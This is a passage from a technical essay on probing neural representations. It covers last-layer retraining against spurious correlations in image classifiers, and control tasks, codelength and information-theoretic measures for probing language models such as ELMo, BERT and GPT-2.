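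1. Train a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.
2. Remove its last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
3. Take images that the network hasn't seen, and drop some at random until all four groups are the same size. This leaves about 500 images.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell waterbirds from landbirds from the 2,048 numbers, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.
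5. Use the result as the new last layer.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The best earlier method, group DRO, reached 91.4%, but it trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and requires a group label for every training image.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and reported the accuracy for each group.

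| Group | Training images | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.9% | 92.6% |

The new layer does better on the conflict examples and slightly worse on the rest. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the background is useful evidence in data where it matches the bird 95% of the time.

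Only the last layer changed, so the rest of the network must already have encoded the birds well. Here a probe revealed a legitimate feature that the model underused, whereas the X-ray researchers were looking for information that a model shouldn't use.

A second experiment supports this without replacing anything. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier on the same birds against a plain grey background, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a classifier trained without any conflict examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. They also found that the classifier's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is much like Model B from the first section, whose answer would always be right if t were set to 0. The strength of each cue varies across real images, so the background outweighs the bird in only some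 of them.

The network is not especially prone to relying on backgrounds. When the researchers reversed the task, so that the network had to recognise the background and the bird was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%.

### Where the knowledge of birds came from

The networks in these experiments had already learned to classify the everyday photographs of ImageNet, which include many species of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this earlier training mattered, both on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy with a new last layer.

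| What the frozen network had learned from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task's own images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task's own images only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Training on Waterbirds added only about four points to what the ImageNet network could already do, so the 92.9% is not evidence that a network learns to recognise birds from Waterbirds in spite of the shortcut. Without ImageNet pretraining, the result was barely better than guessing, so that network had hardly encoded the birds at all. Similarly, a network trained on everyday photographs already encoded race in chest X-rays.

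CelebA provides better evidence than Waterbirds that networks can learn a proper feature alongside a shortcut. The network trained from scratch on CelebA's 162,770 images had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8% with its original last layer and 85.0% with a new one. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets' results to the small size of Waterbirds.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to measure the quality of representations. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network went from 68.8% to 91.1% with a new last layer, while a network trained with group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Group DRO therefore seems to have mainly improved the last layer's weights rather than the representation below it. On all six of the paper's datasets, no specialised training method beat ordinary training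 by more than one or two points once the last layer was new.

Architecture and pretraining made a larger difference. With a newer network, ConvNeXt, they reached 97% on Waterbirds. The same approach did less well on satellite photographs, where the task is to recognise 62 kinds of buildings and land use. It reached only 50% in the region of the world where it did worst, though this was the best result reported at the time.

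### How the probe data decide the result

The new last layer works because its training data are balanced. A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a representation holds two cues, b from the bird and t from the background, each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The bird cue is right in 80% of images, and the background cue is right in a share p of them. If both kinds of bird are equally common and the cues make their errors independently, the best probe computes

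score = b · ln(0.8 / 0.2) + t · ln(p / (1 − p))

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. With p = 0.95, the score is 1.39b + 2.94t. Its sign always follows t, so the probe is right on 95% of all images and on none of the conflict examples where the background is wrong. With p = 0.5, the second logarithm is 0, and the probe follows b and is right 80% of the time in every group.

The representation is the same in both cases, and the first probe would score higher on test images with the original imbalance. Other probes make similar mistakes, for example by following an image's texture.

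Accuracy also depends on whether the network was trained on the images used for balancing. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the four groups using the network's own training images, worst-group accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 92.9% with new images. The network had already fitted its training images, so it represented the conflict examples among them differently from new ones. A class-balanced method, which equalises the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds but not the backgrounds, reached only 74.5%.

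Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They wanted to explain a puzzling claim from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) that retraining the last layer helps even when the retraining data are as unbalanced as the original training set. They varied the ratio of conflict examples to ordinary ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training set and the retraining data, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained networks in the ordinary way on both sets together.

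The new layer clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when they were less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy closely tracked that of an entire network trained on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. This explains the puzzling Waterbirds result, because the earlier team had taken the new layer's data from the validation set, where land and water backgrounds are much more evenly mixed than in the training set.

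*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compared five ways of fitting a last layer on the same frozen representations from four networks. With ordinary fitting, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the dataset and network. The methods designed to protect small groups had average worst-group accuracy between 63% and 95%.

### When training suppresses the proper feature

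A new last layer can help only if the network still represents the proper feature after training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied when networks keep a feature, using artificial images that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to recognise one of the three features, froze the networks and fitted linear probes for all three. They used an untrained network as the baseline.

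In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to recognise one feature generally made that feature easier to read. The other two became harder to read than before training, although the probes still did better than chance.

The researchers then made two features each predict the label perfectly, so that the network could use either one. The networks encoded colour better than shape and shape better than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the feature they encoded less well became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it also predicted the label perfectly.

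A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary digits. Half of them carried a feature that a linear layer can extract, and the other half carried one that requires checking whether digits agree, which a linear layer can't do. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. The network already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

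Unlike the bird classifiers, this network mostly failed to encode the feature that it didn't use. This is probably because it had to learn that feature during training, and little error remained to drive this once the network had learned the easy feature. The bird classifiers had their bird features from the start. Two later papers fit this account. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network learns a strong and frequent shortcut faster than the proper feature early in training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that the order in which a network learns features affects how it represents them.

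Kirichenko and colleagues found the boundary between the two outcomes by training networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half of each image shows the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows the proper feature, which is harder and is either a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe trained on balanced data predicted the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

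When the shortcut always matched, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong, but the probes still did well on the digits and the clothes. As a baseline, the researchers fitted the same probes on networks that had learned only to tell 0 from 1. These probes reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. The original networks clearly beat this baseline only on the digits, with 99%. A probe accuracy of around 92% on coats and dresses is therefore no evidence that the networks had learned anything about clothes.

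### Which layers pick up the shortcut

Probing only the last representation doesn't show which layers are responsible for the features found there. To investigate this, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, retrained parts of a network on different data. They made clean images, with random backgrounds, and skewed images, whose backgrounds almost always match the bird. Training a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on skewed instead of clean images raised its error on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%.

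They then split the network into early layers f and late layers c, and trained each part on either kind of image. If er(f, c) is the error on clean test images, the two main measures are

encoding of the shortcut = er(f skewed, c skewed) − er(f clean, c skewed)

forgetting of the proper feature = er(f skewed, c clean) − er(f clean, c clean)

The first is the damage that disappears when the early layers learn from clean images, and the second is the damage that remains when only the late layers learn from them. They trained the networks side by side on the same birds in the same order, so that only the backgrounds differed. They divided each network into six blocks and moved the split between early and late layers from one block to the next. The table shows each ResNet-18 block's share of the total increase in error on Waterbirds.

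| Block | Encoding of the shortcut | Forgetting of the proper feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

The network picks up the shortcut gradually over the first five blocks, and forgetting happens mostly at the end. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that both processes spanned more than one block in every dataset and architecture they tested. "Forgetting" is slightly misleading for the last layer, which can give the bird too little weight but can't remove anything from the representation it receives.

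The figures mostly support Kirichenko and colleagues, who blame the last layer's weights rather than the features. Training the last layer on clean images repairs two thirds of the damage in this network. The remaining third comes from the layers below. Across the four architectures that Tsoy and Konstantinov tested on Waterbirds, those lower layers accounted for between a fifth and a third of the damage.

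The encoding column also shows that training the last layer on skewed images does almost no harm if the first five blocks were trained on clean images. By the earlier calculation, the bird cue is then so reliable and easy to read that even a probe trained on unbalanced data relies mainly on it. Fixing the early layers would therefore prevent nearly all the damage, and fixing only the last layer would prevent most of it, so it makes little sense to attribute the damage to one or the other.

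### Features that mix the lesion and the patch

Le and colleagues found a harder case in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data have coloured patches stuck to the skin next to the lesion, but none of the malignant ones do. To get balanced data for training the new last layer and for testing, they added patches to some of the malignant images. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%.

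They then mapped which parts of the image each number in the representation responds to. Some numbers respond to the lesion and others to the patch, and a new last layer can separate these easily. But some respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. Although 96% of the new layer's weights were set to zero, it still used some of these mixed numbers.

The accuracy figures have other possible explanations. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in the original training set, so any new layer trained on balanced data would predict "malignant" more often. Accuracy on malignant images with an added patch also rose from 65% to 99%, well above the 86% for those without one. If the added patches look different from real ones, the new layer may have learned to use them as a sign of cancer, a new shortcut introduced by the balanced data.

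*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes the same problem as a trade-off in which the last layer must either keep a mixed number, along with the shortcut, or drop it and lose part of the proper feature. Many image networks average each feature over the whole picture just before the last layer, which merges a bird and its background even if earlier layers kept them apart. The paper proposes replacing this average with a small trainable component that can give different weights to different parts of the picture, and retraining it together with the last layer.

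A probe with a penalty on large weights also tends to favour the directions in which the representation varies most, whether or not they hold the proper feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests whitening, which transforms the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. Whitening improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, but with one retraining method it slightly lowered accuracy on CelebA.

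A new last layer seems unable to correct some of a network's biases. When an image's shape and texture point to different objects, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape in only 21% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on pictures whose original textures had been replaced, and the figure rose to 34%. The figure was 81% for a network trained entirely on such pictures.

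## Parts of speech in ELMo: has the probe learned the task itself?

The bird experiments showed how much a probe's result depends on its training data. The result also depends on how much the probe can learn on its own. Researchers studied this problem most closely with ELMo, a 2018 language model. Far larger models have since replaced ELMo, but researchers still use the methods they developed on it.

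*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which computes three representations of every word in a sentence. Layer 0 is computed from the word's spelling, so a word gets the same numbers wherever it appears. Layers 1 and 2 also use the rest of the sentence. One half of the network processes the sentence from left to right and learns to predict the next word, while the other half processes it from right to left and learns to predict the previous word. Each half contributes 512 numbers per word at each layer, for a total of 1,024.

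ELMo's representation of a word depends on its context. In an ordinary word embedding, the nearest neighbours of "play" are verbs and nouns, mostly related to sport. When Peters and colleagues took ELMo's representation of "play" from a sentence about a Broadway production, the closest match was "play" in a different sentence about actors.

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence with its grammatical class, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The standard dataset for English is the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, which is labelled by hand with 45 tags. Most words nearly always take the same tag, but some depend on the sentence. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". When Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ELMo's frozen representations, it tagged 97.3% of words correctly from layer 1 and 96.8%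 from layer 2. The best purpose-built taggers they listed reached 97.3% to 97.8%. They considered this a direct test of the representations because a linear classifier adds little of its own, and concluded that the lower layer represents syntax better.

### What a probe can learn without the model's help

If a representation gives every word in context a different set of numbers, it loses no information about the input. A probe could then, in principle, identify the word and its context from those numbers and apply any rule to find the tag. With enough hidden units and labelled examples, a probe with a single hidden layer can learn practically any such rule, even if the model only scrambled the words.

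Zhang and Bowman (2018) encountered this problem in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained probes with 1,000 hidden units on networks of the same general type as ELMo. With all the labelled data, the probe on an untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the probe on the best trained one. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, the probe on the best trained network lost only 2 points, while the probe on the untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

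Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network had identified the neighbouring words and memorised which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a representation. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained network. The untrained network's representations contained the information needed to memorise tags, and the full set of labels gave the probe enough examples to do it.

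### A task that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They built a second task with the same words and the same 45 tags, but without any grammar:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in real text.
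3. Relabel the corpus so that each word has its random tag in every sentence. If "market" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the same representations to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The third step matters because if a word got a new random tag each time it occurred, a probe could only guess the tags in new sentences. When each word keeps its tag, a probe that has memorised the tag will get it right in new sentences by recognising the word. Knowing grammar doesn't help, because the tags are random. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

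Hewitt and Liang tried three kinds of probe on layer 1 of ELMo. The hidden layers had 1,000 units each.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags for most words could have reached 97.3% on the real task with little grammatical information from ELMo, so its score is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe's score is better evidence, but that probe still reaches 71.2% on the control task, which is a lot of memorising for a probe that people chose for its simplicity. It has about 46,000 weights to adjust, 1,024 for each of 45 tags.

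Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have got a good score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of ten linear probes with those of ten one-layer probes to see whether they behave differently on the real task. The linear probes more often confused adjectives with nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". The one-layer probes often labelled words ending in "s" in company names, such as "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co.", as plural names when they were singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these probes combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo might not make.

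They also tested a harder property, the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A subject, for instance, depends on its verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of three fixed rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

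### Which limits on the probe work

One response is to weaken the probe. Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to do this, looking for settings that lowered accuracy on the random tags without lowering it on the real ones.

Cutting the one-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, while it still scored 97.2% on real tags. Giving the linear probe a similar bottleneck of 10 numbers raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.2 points. Most probes of the time had hundreds of hidden units, which seems to be much more than tagging requires.

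Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences worked too, as Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest, but it noticeably reduced accuracy on the real task for grammatical dependencies.

Dropout, the most popular method, didn't work. It switches off a random part of the probe's input and hidden units at each training step so that the probe can't rely too heavily on any one of them. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the one-layer probe fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1, and its control accuracy rose. Stopping the training early also had little effect on tagging. Both methods are meant to narrow the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. They probably fail here because the control task has little such gap, since a memorised list of words and tags works just as well on new sentences.

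The most selective probes were still linear after all this tuning. But probes with hidden layers remained the most accurate on grammatical dependencies, so ELMo seems to encode some information about sentence structure that researchers would miss if they used only the simplest probes.

### The ranking of ELMo's layers

Peters and colleagues had found layer 1 slightly better than layer 2 for tagging. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They added an untrained network that takes ELMo's layer 0 as input and mixes each word with its context using random weights.

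| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: random tags | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real tags | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, and a probe with a hidden layer is no more accurate on layer 2 than on the untrained network. But selectivity is highest on layer 2 and lowest on the untrained network for both types of probe.

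Hewitt and Liang explain this by how easily a probe can identify a word from its representation. Word identity is useful for tagging because most words nearly always have the same tag. Layer 1 is closer to the word embeddings and preserves word identity better, so its probes' small lead might come from identifying words rather than from a better representation of grammar. Probes on layer 2 have less information about word identity and still do almost as well, so they must rely more on information that ELMo computed from the context.

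This is a good reason to doubt the ranking by accuracy, but I would be wrong to replace it with the ranking by selectivity.

Selectivity rises when a layer encodes tags better, but it also rises when the layer makes words harder to recognise. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on random tags, so the whole gain in selectivity comes from the loss of information about words.

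### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing the probe's size by hand. They imagine a sender who has the representations of a set of words along with their tags, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender has to transmit the tags in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits used is the codelength. The codelength is short if the representations make the tags easy to predict.

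Without a probe, the sender needs log₂ K bits for each label, where K is the number of possible labels. For 45 tags that is 5.49 bits, or about 5.2 million bits for the 950,028 words in the training data. With a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, the sender needs only −log₂ p bits for that tag, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and a complicated probe would take many bits to send. The online code gets around this by letting both sides train the same probe as they go. They agree on its design, its random starting weights and the training method. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost. Both then train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. With S blocks, the codelength is

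L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their representations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and each new block roughly doubled the total sent.

This hypothetical example uses 800 labels with four possible values, so an unencoded label takes 2 bits. It compares a property that is easy to extract from the representation with one that is hard to extract. To keep the arithmetic simple, the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

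| Block | Labels | Easy property: probability | Easy property: bits | Hard property: probability | Hard property: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | 800 | | 292 | | 729 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate. Their codelengths still differ by a factor of 2.5 because the hard property took many more examples to learn. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits.

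Voita and Titov also used a second method, the variational code, in which the sender does transmit the probe. The cost of its weights depends on how precisely they have to be known:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the code length of the probe, which measures how far the distribution β, from which the sender draws the weights, is from a distribution α that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The second term is the expected code length of the labels y given the representations x. Training minimises the sum and removes hidden units that add more to the first term than they take off the second.

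They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell of the table gives the figure for real tags, then the figure for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

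At layer 1, accuracy on the two tasks differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, which makes sense because the random tags depend only on the word itself, and that is all layer 0 holds. Even there, the random tags have the longer code. Their code is longer because they need a larger probe. With the variational code at layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the random ones.

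Codelength was also more stable. When Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and depths of probe on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Changing only the probe's random starting weights was enough to reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by codelength. The code for real tags was shorter with layer 1 each time, so codelength supports the original ranking rather than the one by selectivity. The codes for random tags grow longer from layer to layer, which fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation that words become harder to recognise in higher layers.

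A codelength still needs a baseline. On a different collection of labelled text, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. The online code for part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits from layer 0, 294 from the first random layer and 192 from the first trained layer. Mixing in context with random weights therefore achieved more than half of the trained layer's saving over layer 0. Researchers have since also used codelength to measure how easily they can extract shortcut features.

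Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength also depends on the size of the dataset. One representation might have the shorter code for 1,000 labels and another for a million. They propose fixing the quality of the predictions instead, and measuring how much it takes to reach that quality.

### The case for the most powerful probe

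Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of limiting the probe. They start from the usual description of probing as an attempt to find out how much information a representation holds about a property. Information theory already has an exact definition of this, called mutual information. For a tag T and a representation R,

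I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before one sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly because it depends on the true probabilities p of the tags. A probe provides an estimate q of these probabilities, and its average cost in bits per label is

cost of the probe = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

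The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So the probe's cross-entropy is never below H(T | R), and H(T) minus the cross-entropy is never above the mutual information. Deliberately weakening the probe only makes this estimate of the mutual information worse, so one should use the best probe available, whatever its size. On this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe having learned the task, because a probe can predict on new data only what can be predicted from the representation.

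In their second argument they go further, claiming that the representations almost certainly hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. They can't hold more, because a layer can only pass on what it receives. They also hold no less if every sentence gets different representations, since one could then reconstruct the sentence from them, and with lists of hundreds of numbers this is almost certain. We know this before training a probe, and it applies to every model of this kind, trained or not, so even a perfect probe would teach us only about English.

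Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly. The control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, so it lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting, and no method can do better on it than a lookup table. Selectivity also penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. Hewitt and Liang's larger probes got some singular company names wrong, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that larger probes make fewer mistakes overall and are therefore less likely to mislead.

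I(T; R) follows from its definition, and the argument from it seems correct, but the experiments in the same paper show where it stops being useful. Pimentel and colleagues compared two models in eleven languages: a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words, and fastText, which gives each word the same embedding in every context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while fastText left 0.23.

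In theory this can't happen, because one could recover the word from BERT's representation and look up its fastText embedding. The probes didn't learn to do this from the 37,769 labelled Turkish words in their training data. Pimentel and colleagues give this explanation and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a definition of this kind shortly before. It begins with the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. According to information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are useless to anyone else. Decryption makes the messages far more useful without adding to their mutual information with the plans.

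Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average cost, in bits, of predicting Y from X with a predictor in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can achieve without seeing X, and V-information is how much seeing X reduces that loss. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing X can increase V-information, though it can never increase mutual information.

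In the two-number example from the first section, s and t agree in 90% of cases, and a linear probe can't predict when. The uncertainty about whether they agree is 0.47 bits. Knowing both numbers removes all of it, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits, but the linear V-information is 0. If the next layer of a network multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. The mutual information is still 0.47 bits, but the linear V-information rises to 0.47 bits. A measure for studying what networks do should reflect this change.

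Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing makes little sense if it estimates mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) responded in *Conditional probing* that it should estimate V-information instead. They note that if a program gave each sentence a serial number, the number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does, although the serial numbers would be impractical to work with.

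They also used it to compare ELMo's layers again. Researchers usually subtract a baseline, here the score of a probe on layer 0, from the score of a probe on a higher layer. This penalises a higher layer for losing information about the word itself, even if it has gained other information about grammar. In conditional probing, one probe gets both layers side by side and the other gets only layer 0:

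conditional score = score(layer 0 and higher layer together) − score(layer 0 alone)

The difference is what the higher layer adds. For detailed English tags and linear probes, the results in bits were as follows.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Conditional probing | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Layer 1 is still ahead, but only slightly. Most of its apparent lead came from information about words that was already in layer 0. This is probably the fairest comparison, since it accounts for word identity without giving an advantage to a layer that has lost it. In RoBERTa, a later model related to BERT, Hewitt and colleagues found that the grammatical information a word's context adds also lasts into deeper layers than the usual method suggests.

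V-information doesn't specify which set V to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and they deliberately don't recommend a particular set. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on V-information to compare representations. Like any probe score, V-information doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Other researchers have tested whether BERT uses parts of speech by intervening on the model.

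### How far apart the two sides are

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that Hewitt and Liang had asked a valid question and that the two sides' methods nearly coincide. They rearrange the equation for the cost of a probe:

cost of the probe = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is fixed, so the loss can be low either because the representation holds a lot of information about the tags or because the probe has come close to the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the first as the representation encoding the property and the second as the probe having learned the task. This only partly answers Pimentel and colleagues. The last term can't fall below zero, so a good probe can use all the information in the representation but can't add to it.

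They then compare the two ways of choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels. Pimentel and colleagues keep the labels and replace the representation with a simpler one, such as a fixed embedding for each word. If both sides measure their results in bits, each method estimates the information gained with an error of the form

error = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c) + constant

where c marks the control. The error is small if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well. With perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that have nothing to do with the probe.

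That condition requires the random labels to be independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because each word has a fixed tag and the word can be identified from the representation. The experiments also support the claim less well than the algebra does. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by both methods. The rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because switching from accuracy to bits within one method gives similarly low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. It seems more natural to conclude that none of these rankings agree much. The two methods did lead to similar rules of thumb, such as a small weight decay and a hidden layer of about 40 units.

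Pimentel and Cotterell, who had been on the other side, later moved closer to their critics. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they write that the earlier analysis did not account for the limited data a probe learns from. They now measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing N labelled examples. The measure starts at zero and, under certain conditions, approaches mutual information as N grows, or V-information if the learner can use only a limited set of predictors. Codelength, by contrast, grows without limit as labels are added.

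The new measure is negative when a representation leaves the learner worse off than having none. This happened with BERT and similar models when there were few examples of grammatical dependencies in English, because the learner overfitted their long lists of numbers. FastText helped even with few examples, but with more data, BERT and similar models helped more. This illustrates Whitney and colleagues' objection that a comparison can depend on the size of the dataset. By this point, both sides were asking how quickly a probe can learn a property, and they disagreed mostly about how to measure it.

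### What a control task measures

Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags, since no model could have encoded them in advance. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on the 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. They placed trainable vectors in front of the sentence instead of using a separate probe. They kept GPT-2's own weights frozen and trained the vectors to make the model predict the right tag as the next word.

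They compared this method with ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

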